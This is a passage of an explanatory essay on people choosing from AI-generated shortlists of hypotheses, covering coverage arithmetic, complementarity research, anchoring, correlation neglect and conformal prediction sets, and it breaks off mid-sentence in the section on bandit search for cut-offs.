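# Human selection among machine-generated hypotheses in decision support

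## How the arrangement works and how its errors add up

Many decision-support systems take the data on a case and produce several possible answers, and a person then picks one or rejects them all. A radiologist may get a list of diagnoses, and a police examiner may get a row of similar faces. The person makes the final choice, but the system has already narrowed what they are likely to consider. How often the final answer is right depends on how often the list includes the right answer, how often the person picks it when it is there, and how often they find it when it isn't.

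A 59-year-old woman came to an emergency department after four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Magnetic resonance imaging showed a mass in the eye socket, and other scans showed masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal bone in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and to get tissue for a diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave the description and images to GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model that also processes pictures, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. The model listed metastatic carcinoma (a cancer that has spread from another organ), lymphoma of the eye socket, orbital pseudotumor (an inflammation that looks like a tumor), sarcoma of the eye socket, and sarcoidosis. The list did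 not include the correct diagnosis, uveal melanoma, which is a cancer that starts inside the eye.

A conventional classifier scores every label it knows, sorts the labels by score, and shows either a fixed number from the top or everything above a cut-off. Spitzer and colleagues point out that GPT-4 ranked its list without calculating explicit probabilities, and that the order probably reflects patterns in its training data. So a doctor reading the list cannot tell how far the first diagnosis is ahead of the second. The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked the same model to diagnose the same woman step by step, it gave the correct diagnosis, metastatic ocular melanoma, which was missing from the list of five.

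The doctor can now accept the first diagnosis, select one further down, or override the list and write something else. Accepting "metastatic carcinoma" would send the clinicians looking for an original tumor elsewhere in the body, when that tumor was in the eye the surgeons had just removed. The laboratory's examination of the eye would probably expose this mistake, but many decisions get no such check. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes AI-assisted decisions as a repeating cycle in which data come in, the system suggests something, the person decides, and the person learns from the outcome when to trust the suggestions. If the outcome arrives years later, or never, the person has little chance to learn which lists were bad.

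A *hypothesis* here is a possible explanation of what someone has observed. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses diagnosis as the standard example, where the symptoms need explaining and the diseases are the candidate causes. Miller draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, which runs from an observation back to its likely cause. A person notices something surprising, thinks up possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, settles on one for the time being, and reopens the question if new evidence turns up. A machine-generated list takes over the second step, thinking up causes, but in Peirce's scheme weighing the evidence can also suggest new hypotheses. A doctor might think of melanoma, for example, after wondering why a carcinoma would turn up in an eye that had been blind for years, but may not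 do so when choosing from a list of five diagnoses.

The *candidate list* is the set of hypotheses the system shows, ranked or unranked, and its *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the right answer. The usual measure for ranked lists is *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases with the right answer among the first *k* items. Spitzer and colleagues used twenty cases. GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis first in 13 of them (a top-1 accuracy of 65%) and among the first two in 16 (a top-2 accuracy of 80%). In the other four, the right diagnosis was not on the five-item list at all, so the list had the same coverage as a list of two but gave the doctor more to read. Twenty cases are too few to show much about GPT-4 in general, but they show that a longer list does not always cover more.

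### Degrees of control

Engineers had a scale for this kind of arrangement long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels of automation, from the human doing the whole job to the computer doing it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In their version, the computer offers no help at level 1, shows every option at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, the computer acts first and the human at most hears about it afterward.

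Shortlists sit at level 3 on the scale and require a person to pick an option. The nearest levels differ in ways that affect error. When the system offers a single suggestion for approval, the person never sees the runner-up. When the system acts unless someone vetoes it, inattention counts as consent, even if the doctor was simply called away.

The 2000 revision also separated four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In the eye case, GPT-4 did much of the analysis and narrowed the selection to five options, but it did not carry out any decision. The phrase "a human makes the final decision" describes only the selection, so it can be true even when a machine did most of the analysis behind it.

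A *strict* system lets the person choose only from the list it shows, while a *lenient* one also accepts other answers. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a strict system, in which an algorithm gives a doctor its top *k* of *n* labels and the doctor must choose one. Spitzer and colleagues used a lenient system, in which radiologists typed their diagnoses into an empty field.

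### The arithmetic

Every case belongs to one of two groups: the right answer is on the list or it isn't. The pair's accuracy is the sum of what the person gets right in each group:

accuracy = coverage × P(right pick | answer listed) + (1 − coverage) × P(person finds it anyway | answer not listed)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula is an identity that comes only from sorting and counting cases, so it requires no assumptions about people or machines and doesn't determine how large any of the terms will be.

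Suppose the machine's list contains the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the person picks it in 85% of those, or 765. In the other 100 cases, the person comes up with the right answer unprompted 20 times. Overall, the person is right in 785 cases, or 78.5%.

A person's accuracy when choosing from the system's list means little without the accuracy of the person and the system working alone. If the person gets 78.5% right with the list and 76% without it, the list has raised their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. But if the system's first suggestion, unchecked, is right 82% of the time, the pair is still 3.5 points less accurate than the system alone.

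Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it *human augmentation* when the pair beats the person alone and *synergy* when the pair beats both the person and the machine. Donahue and colleagues, like most computer scientists in this area, call synergy *complementarity*. The invented pair has augmentation without complementarity, which is also the average pattern across the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled in *AutoAnalysis*.

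Augmentation can still be the relevant test in settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, which Vaccaro and colleagues mention. The identity also gives every mistake equal weight. A person who makes more errors than the machine but fewer catastrophic ones could be worth having, and an accuracy figure would not show it.

Splitting the 900 listed cases further shows how the hypothetical pair does worse than the machine. The first suggestion is right in 820 cases, and the right answer is lower on the list in the other 80. The example assumes that the person's 765 right picks divide between the two groups as follows.

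| Where the right answer stood | Cases | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 820 | 725 | 95 |
| Lower on the list | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Not on the list | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 215 |

The machine alone would have been right in all 820 cases in the top row and in none of the others. The person adds 60 right answers that the machine would have missed, 40 from lower on the list and 20 from outside it, but loses 95 that the machine had right. Donahue and colleagues base their analysis on the same comparison. They call the additions good events and the losses bad events, and the pair beats the algorithm when good events are more probable than bad events.

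Picking correctly 85% of the time is worse than always taking the first item, which would be right in 820 of the 900 listed cases, or 91%. A person who also supplies the right answer in 20 cases where the list lacks it still needs 800 right picks, or 89%, to match the machine.

Better coverage improves accuracy up to a point. At the rates above, each additional case in which the list contains the answer adds 0.65 of a right answer on average, the difference between 85% and 20%. If those rates held, the pair would match the machine's 82% accuracy at a little over 95% coverage. But they may well not hold, because the usual way to raise coverage is to lengthen the list, which gives the person more wrong answers to choose from. If coverage rose to 95% but the rate of right picks dropped to 80%, accuracy would be 77%, lower than before.

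A list of every possible label has full coverage but gives the person no information, so the formula returns the person's unaided accuracy of 76%. A strict list of one label leaves the person no choice, so the formula returns the machine's accuracy of 82%. Donahue and colleagues ask when a list of intermediate length can be more accurate than both.

### Where the errors enter

The person's 215 mistakes come from different failures, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The first is the system's failure to list the correct answer, which happens in 100 cases. A lenient system lets the person correct this omission, but only if they notice that nothing on the list fits and know what does. Suppose the person rejects the list in 50 of these cases, then answers correctly in 20 and incorrectly in 30. In the other 50 cases, called *missed overrides*, the person chooses from the list even though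 it does not contain the correct answer.

When the correct answer is on the list, the person can still choose a wrong item (a *wrong pick*) or reject the whole list (a *needless override*). Suppose 110 of the 135 mistakes in these cases are wrong picks and 25 are needless overrides. The other 80 of the 215 total mistakes are 50 missed overrides and 30 failed repairs.

Making the system strict would prevent the needless overrides, but also the 20 successful repairs. In the 25 cases where the person needlessly overrode the list, they would have to choose from it instead. Strictness would improve the overall result only if they chose correctly in more than 20 of those 25 cases. Training people to be more suspicious may turn some missed overrides into rejections, but it doesn't teach them the right answer, and it is likely to produce more needless overrides as well.

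*Automation bias* is the tendency to go along with what a system suggests or omits, despite having evidence against it. Miller traces it to the belief that a machine's output must be right because a machine produced it, and contrasts it with *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of machine advice that the same person would accept from a human. When the system gives a list of candidates, it is easy to overlook that omissions can mislead too. A doctor may wrongly assume that melanoma has been ruled out because it isn't among the five names.

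A missed override does not prove automation bias. A radiologist who would never have thought of uveal melanoma, with or without the list, has simply failed to make a hard diagnosis. Detecting the bias requires a comparison with what similar people do without the system, or with a correct one. The same comparison reveals losses that the totals hide. The invented person went from 760 right answers alone to 785 with the list, a net gain of 25. That could mean 25 cases gained and none lost, or 85 gained and 60 lost. Those 60 would be *counterfactual harm*, meaning cases the person would have got right alone but got wrong with the system.

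None of these rates is fixed for a given person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists people becoming less vigilant after a run of accurate outputs as one way such pairings fail. If so, a system that leaves out the right answer less often may also make people worse at noticing when it is missing, which would reduce the benefit of the higher coverage.

Coverage is the easiest of the three quantities in the identity to measure. Developers can measure it on past cases with known answers, without observing anyone using the lists. They can also keep it at a chosen level on similar new cases with conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to set the list's cut-off. Measuring the other two quantities requires observing people as they work with the lists. The chance that someone finds an unlisted answer is especially hard to estimate for a system with high coverage, because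 few lists omit the answer. At 99% coverage, it is missing in about ten of every 1,000 cases.

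## When choosing from a shortlist beats either party alone

A person choosing from an algorithm's shortlist can be more accurate than either would be alone if the two make different mistakes. Donahue and colleagues show this in a model of a strict system, where the algorithm ranks *n* possible answers, one of which is best, and shows its top *k*. The person also ranks the answers and picks the one they rank highest among those *k*. The shortlist has the same length in every case, unlike a prediction set, whose length varies with the system's uncertainty.

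Both rankings contain mistakes. Donahue and colleagues describe these with the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of noisy rankings. The more *inversions* (pairs of items in the wrong order) a ranking has, the less likely it is. A ranking with *d* inversions has probability e^(−φd) / Z, where φ (phi) measures accuracy and Z makes the probabilities of all possible rankings add up to 1. If e^(−φ) = 0.5, each extra inversion halves the probability.

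### Three items, two on the list

Take three items, with item 1 the best and item 3 the worst, and let the algorithm show two of them. Both parties have e^(−φ) = 0.5. The six possible orders then have these probabilities:

| Order | Inversions | Probability | List, if this is the algorithm's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8/21 | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4/21 | 1 and 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4/21 | 1 and 2 |
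| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2/21 | 2 and 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2/21 | 1 and 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1/21 | 2 and 3 |

Either party alone puts item 1 first with probability 12/21, or 57.1%. The list contains items 1 and 2 with probability 12/21, items 1 and 3 with probability 6/21, and items 2 and 3 with probability 3/21. The person ranks item 1 above item 2 in orders that add up to 14/21 (66.7%), and above item 3 in orders that add up to 16/21 (76.2%). If the two rankings are independent, the pair picks item 1 with probability

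(12/21 × 14/21) + (6/21 × 16/21) = 264/441 = 59.9%.

The pair is right 2.7 percentage points more often than either party alone. In 20.0% of all cases, the pair is right when the algorithm alone would have been wrong (a good event), and in 17.2% the pair is wrong when the algorithm alone would have been right (a bad event).

Donahue and colleagues prove that good and bad events come in matched pairs. Swapping item 1 with the algorithm's top-ranked item, in both parties' rankings, turns a good event into a bad one. There are therefore equally many of each, and the person and algorithm together can only gain if the good events are more probable. In the example, the two events are equally likely in five of the six matched pairs, so the whole gain comes from the sixth. In its good event, the algorithm ranks the items 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them in the correct order, with probability 16/441.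 In the matching bad event, the algorithm ranks them 1, 3, 2 and the person ranks them in reverse order, with probability 4/441.

The same argument proves that if the two rankings are independent and equally accurate, showing exactly two items always makes the person and algorithm together more accurate than either alone, however many items there are in total. With two items on the list, a good event requires that the algorithm ranked the best item second, so the swap removes only one inversion from its ranking. The swap also adds at least one inversion to the person's ranking, so the bad event is never more likely than the good one. On a longer list, the algorithm may have ranked the best item third or lower, so the swap can remove several inversions and the proof no longer works.

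The result doesn't depend much on the Mallows model. Donahue and colleagues also simulated a model in which each item has a true value and each party estimates that value with random error. With ten items and a shortlist of two, the pair still beat either party alone when the two were equally accurate.

### When one party is better

In the example, if the person's accuracy stays at 57.1%, the pair is right more often than either alone as long as the algorithm's own accuracy is between 50.6% and 61.4%. So a person can gain from working with a somewhat less accurate algorithm. But once the algorithm is more than about four points better than the person, it does better alone than the pair does.

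For a shortlist of two drawn from three items, Donahue and colleagues prove that a more accurate person always gains from an algorithm whose accuracy parameter φ is at least the person's φ divided by 1.3 and no more than 0.3 below it. The range is much narrower when the algorithm is more accurate. If its φ is at least 1 and exceeds the person's by 0.15 or more, the pair can't beat it.

It matters whether the better party is the person or the algorithm. Suppose one party alone is right 64.1% of the time and the other 51.0%. The pair is right 61.7% of the time if the person is the better one, and 58.1% if the algorithm is. Improving the algorithm soon adds little because the best item is already on the list nearly every time, whereas a better person chooses better from every list. In this example, neither pair reaches the 64.1% that the better party achieves alone, because the gap between the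 parties is too wide.

### Anchoring

So far the person's ranking has ignored the algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues model anchoring with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. They replace the number of inversions in the person's order with a weighted average:

distance = (1 − w) × (inversions relative to the correct order) + w × (inversions relative to the algorithm's order)

At *w* = 1 the person takes the algorithm's order as the truth and adds noise to it. In the three-item example with equal noise, the person then keeps the algorithm's first item above its second with probability 2/3, for the same reason that item 1 stayed above item 2 in 14/21 of cases before. The algorithm ranks item 1 first with probability 12/21 and second with probability 6/21, so the pair picks it with probability

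(12/21 × 2/3) + (6/21 × 1/3) = 10/21 = 47.6%.

With full anchoring, the pair does almost ten points worse than either party alone. The person no longer contributes any knowledge of their own, and their noise mostly makes the algorithm's ordering worse. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring makes the pair worse than the algorithm for any list of two or more items, however accurate the two parties are.

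Weaker anchoring also hurts the pair's performance. In the example, a weight of 0.25 lowers the pair to 57.0%, which eliminates the gain, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 53.8%. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found that the pair can withstand more anchoring with short lists than with long ones. If the anchoring is strong enough, the best list has only one item, which leaves the person no choice to make.

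### When both parties know the same things

Two rankings can also be similar without any anchoring, because both parties looked at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

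Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and they calculate its cost for a person who has to estimate a number. The evidence consists of many small cues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the person, the AI and the background knowledge they start from are all equally informative, and set the scale so that either party alone has an average squared error of 0.5. Their formulas then give the following errors for the person with the AI's help:

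| Overlap | Error if the person allows for it | Error if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 75% | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.487 | 0.533 |

The middle column shows the gain shrinking as the AI provides less new information. The gain never becomes a loss, because a person who understands the overlap can give the AI less weight. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared cues twice and, in this example, does worse with the AI than without it once the overlap passes 75%.

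Even a weak AI helps a person who neglects correlation if the overlap is below one half, but above one half a weak AI does harm and only a sufficiently informative one helps. At 50% overlap, the AI alone beats the assisted person once its signal is about 1.4 times as precise as the person's own. Amin and colleagues conclude that, as the AI improves, it eventually outperforms the assisted person in every such case, unless people get better at using it.

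These results assume normally distributed evidence, squared error, and a person who knows exactly how reliable each source is and misjudges only how the sources are related. Because estimating a number differs from picking from a list, the thresholds don't carry over to shortlists, but the reason for the loss probably does. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also includes the correlation between the two parties' errors in its analysis.

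### What anyone can guarantee in advance

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on fixed rules that combine two parties' probabilities into one answer. If such a rule never does worse than the *less* accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. The theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, that the rule uses no information besides the probabilities, and that each party's probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the cases given 80%, exactly 80% turn out positive.

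Nine invented patients show what goes wrong:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| 1 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of illness to five patients, of whom four are ill, and 25% to the other four, of whom one is ill, so each is right about seven of the nine. They disagree about two patients, neither of whom is ill. Following whoever is more confident, meaning further from 50%, means choosing the 80% estimate for both, which leaves only six patients classified correctly. Averaging the probabilities gives 52.5% for those two patients, so it also wrongly classifies them as ill.

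Someone who had kept records of the disagreements would have seen that neither of these patients was ill, and could have got eight right. Calibration measures how often each party is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem, which are to have independent errors or to have data on both parties' predictions together with the outcomes. Donahue and colleagues assume independence, so their positive result doesn't contradict this one. A hospital can't assume independence, so it would have to collect the data.

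The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one party decides and the other intervenes only when it is certain. Being 95% confident isn't enough for the guarantee, because that figure may be far off in exactly the cases where the parties disagree. But the theorem is about the worst case, so a rule that fails in some conceivable setting may still work well in most real ones.

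An AI's confidence scores can be useful if they separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models a person who follows the AI only when it is likelier to be right than they are. In the model, a person who is right 70% of the time reaches 84% when paired with an AI that is also 70% accurate but gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones 92% of the time. With an AI that is 80% accurate but manages this separation only 64% of the time, the pair reaches 81%. The model assumes that the person knows their own accuracy and can work out what the AI's scores mean. In an experiment where 110 people judged which color of dot was most common, people decided better when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

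Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make fewer assumptions and derive a condition that researchers can check after the fact. It applies to questions with two possible answers, and checking it requires the person's own judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision. They assume nothing about how the person combines the two judgments, except that when both agree, the final decision agrees with them. The pair then beats either party alone if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right when the person rejects its answer, and the person's own answer was wrong more often than right when they switch to the AI's.

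Much like the good and bad events, this only tallies cases. It doesn't show how to meet the condition, but it does show where a given pair loses cases. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. The pair beat both parties in three of them. The table compares one failure with one success.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
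|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |
| Kept own answer, AI was wrong | 202 | 954 |
| Kept own answer, AI was right | 238 | 251 |
| Switched to AI, AI was right | 46 | 827 |
| Switched to AI, AI was wrong | 21 | 540 |

In each of the four studies where the pair failed, Campagner and colleagues counted far more cases of doctors wrongly keeping their own answer (102 to 649) than of doctors wrongly giving up a correct one (12 to 75). These doctors trusted the AI too little, which is the opposite of how the paper explains the failures. It describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The doctors had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn.

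### What the experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone.

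Results varied widely around this average. On decision tasks, where people chose among a fixed set of options, as they do with a shortlist, the combination scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better party alone. On creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

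Who was better alone mattered even more. When the person was, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
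| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The asymmetry is in the direction that Donahue and colleagues predict, but it is weak evidence for their model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and AI advice usually improves people's decisions at least a little. Any improvement puts the pair ahead of both parties if the person was already better than the AI, but a person who was far worse has to improve a great deal just to match it. The analysis also doesn't separate shortlists from single suggestions, so it doesn't test the theorem about lists of two.

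Later work mostly confirms the average. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 171 results, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better party alone, or 0.20 worse after they removed outlying experiments. The new studies hardly overlap with the old ones, so this is close to an independent replication. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but that comparison was exploratory. The trend over time is less clear. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

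A serious objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right, so they couldn't find out when the AI was reliable. In studies that gave both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together tended to beat the better party alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other features of those studies could account for the difference.

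Another objection is that people in most experiments received one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. They got 55.5% right alone. Conversation raised this by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, and by 16 points with a small Llama model that scored 39%. People improved even on questions the model couldn't answer on its own.

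Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. People with AI advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. A conventional shortlist is much closer to this setup than to a conversation, because the person can't ask why something is missing. Offering more than one answer may soften the effect.

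Combining judgments without asking anyone to choose avoids some of these problems. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because the two made systematically different errors that canceled out. The different errors that the theory requires therefore exist, at least in medical diagnosis, so the losses in the experiments must come largely from how people use the AI's output.

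### Is complementarity the right test?

Some researchers doubt that complementarity, where a human and an AI together beat either alone, should be the goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the test is relative, so two very poor decision-makers pass it if they are slightly less poor together. It uses average accuracy, so a pair can pass while doing worse for one group of patients. It also leaves out time and effort, so a gain of a tenth of a point that doubles the time per case counts the same as a large gain that takes no extra effort. And because applying the test requires the right answers, it can only describe past performance and can't be used to decide whom to believe about the next patient. They would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside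 others such as whether the result holds after the AI is updated.

These are good reasons to report more than one number, but the comparison remains necessary. If a hospital keeps a doctor in the process because it believes doctor and AI together are more accurate, it has to compare the pair with the AI alone. If its reasons are legal or ethical, the comparison still shows how much accuracy it is giving up.

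The test also gives little indication of how much better the pair could have done. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead examines whether each party has information that the other leaves unused. Riedl and Weidmann compare the pair with an ideal chooser who always takes the right answer when either party has it. In the experiment with one-way advice, the pairs beat both parties on average but achieved only 21% to 38% of the ideal chooser's gain.

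## Shortlists with a statistical guarantee

The fixed-length shortlists that Donahue and colleagues modeled are longer than necessary when the system is nearly certain and often too short when it has little idea. Prediction sets avoid this problem by varying in length. If a designer uses conformal prediction to set their cut-off, the lists are guaranteed to contain the right answer in at least a chosen share of similar new cases, say 90%. The guarantee doesn't cover how well people choose from the lists, which has to be tested in experiments.

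### Setting the cut-off

The method needs a classifier that gives every possible answer *y* for a case *x* a score, f_y(x), between 0 and 1. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, use the standard procedure:

1. Collect *m* past cases with known answers, separate from the ones that trained the classifier. This is the *calibration set*.
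2. For each of these cases, calculate 1 − f_y(x) for the right answer. This *conformal score* is close to 0 if the classifier favored the right answer and close to 1 if it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the *m* scores and take the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of lists that the designer will allow to miss the right answer.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose own score, 1 − f_y(x), is no higher than the cut-off.

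With m = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every answer to which the classifier gives 0.15 or more. If the classifier gives four diagnoses 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, only the first goes on the list. If it gives them 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, the first three do. If it gives eight diagnoses 0.125 each, the list is empty. An empty list lacks the right answer, so the system can let the person choose from every label instead.

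The 90% comes from ranking the conformal score of the new case's right answer, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 old scores. If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The right answer is on the list when its score ranks among the first 90, which happens with probability 90/100.

For other values of *m* and α the rounding makes a small difference, and the general theorem is

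1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m+1)

where X is the new case, Y its right answer and C(X) the list, so the middle term is the coverage. With 99 calibration cases, coverage lies between 90% and 91%. The upper limit, which requires that no two scores tie, shows that the method doesn't reach its target simply by listing everything.

The theorem holds for any classifier, although a bad one produces long lists. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the old and new cases arrived carries no information. The assumption fails if this year's patients differ systematically from last year's.

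### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the coverage from any one calibration set can be higher or lower. Straitouri and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage. With 99 calibration cases, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so two hospitals could follow the same procedure and end up with 87% and 93% coverage. With 999 cases, the standard deviation drops below one point.

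The figure doesn't apply to an individual patient either. If four in five cases are easy, lists that contain the right answer in every easy case and half of the hard ones have 90% coverage. But a doctor with a hard case has a 50% chance of getting a list without the right answer. Coverage can be similarly low for any group of patients without a separate cut-off.

Shortlists are especially likely to miss rare answers, because these contribute little to average coverage. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species, a few very common and most rare. With coverage set to 90%, the lists averaged 1.57 names, but for 421 of the species they contained the right name less than half the time.

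One remedy is to give each species its own cut-off. No species then had coverage below 50%, but the average list grew to 780 names. The lists grew because, at 90% coverage, the formula yields a cut-off only for species with at least nine calibration photographs, and any species with fewer goes on every list.

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first divides the classifier's score for a species by how common that species is. A plant that scores 0.02 and makes up 0.01% of the training pictures then ranks above one that scores 0.60 and makes up 2%. This cut the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180, with lists of 2.57 names on average, and it keeps the overall 90% guarantee. Designers can also add weight to answers that matter more. When Ding and colleagues did this for 33 species at risk of extinction, coverage of those species rose and the lists grew slightly longer.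 The second compromise takes a weighted average of the common cut-off and the species' own. Even with 99% of the weight on the species' own, lists averaged 7.6 names instead of 780. The guaranteed coverage drops to 80%, though actual coverage stayed close to 90%.

Whether a longer list helps depends on who uses it. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert who recognizes the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. A longer list doesn't make the expert less accurate. When the list contains the answer, the guesser is right half the time with two names and almost never with 780. Real people are somewhere in between, so a designer who wants good decisions has to find out how the list's users choose.

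### Choosing the cut-off for the person

The theorem holds for any α, so it doesn't settle whether to aim for 90% coverage or 99%. Lowering α makes the lists longer and less likely to omit the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues look for the α at which people are right most often in a strict system, where they must choose from the list.

The cut-off is always one of the *m* calibration scores, so the search has only *m* values to try. For each, Straitouri and colleagues estimate how accurate the person would be, subtract a margin of error, and keep the cut-off with the highest result. They prove that, with high probability, the person's accuracy at this cut-off is within twice the margin of the best achievable.

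The estimate comes from records of how people answer without help. Suppose a doctor seeing patients with lymphoma says lymphoma 60% of the time, carcinoma 30% and sarcoma 10%. If the list shows only lymphoma and sarcoma, the model assumes she still chooses between those two in the same 6-to-1 ratio, so she is right 0.6/0.7 = 86% of the time. This is a strong assumption, because a doctor who was leaning toward carcinoma and doesn't find it on the list may choose between the other two differently. The first tests of the method also used the model to simulate people's choices, so they couldn't check this assumption.

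The coverage theorem requires the designer to fix α without looking at the calibration set, so it no longer applies if the designer searches that set for the best α. Straitouri and colleagues use a different guarantee: with enough calibration cases, the coverage will probably lie within a chosen distance of 1 − α. Their result about the person's accuracy doesn't depend on conformal prediction and would hold for any rule that makes lists longer or shorter by moving one threshold.

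Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, drop the model of the person and learn the best cut-off from people's actual answers. To do so quickly they assume that extra wrong options never help. They state this in two strengths:

- *Interventional monotonicity*: if two lists both contain the right answer and one is part of the other, people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter one.
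- *Counterfactual monotonicity*: anyone who picks the right answer from the longer list would also have picked it from the shorter one.

The second assumption implies the first. Researchers can test the first by showing different lists to different people, but they can't test the second, because nobody can meet the same case for the first time twice. The second assumption would fail, for example, if someone recognized a dog only because the word "bear" on the list made them look at the ears again.

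The search itself is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which an algorithm learns which of several options pays best by trying them. Each cut-off is an option. A person labels a case using the list that one cut-off produces, and the algorithm records whether the answer was right. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns about one cut-off from each answer. Under counterfactual monotonicity and a strict system, one answer carries over to many others:

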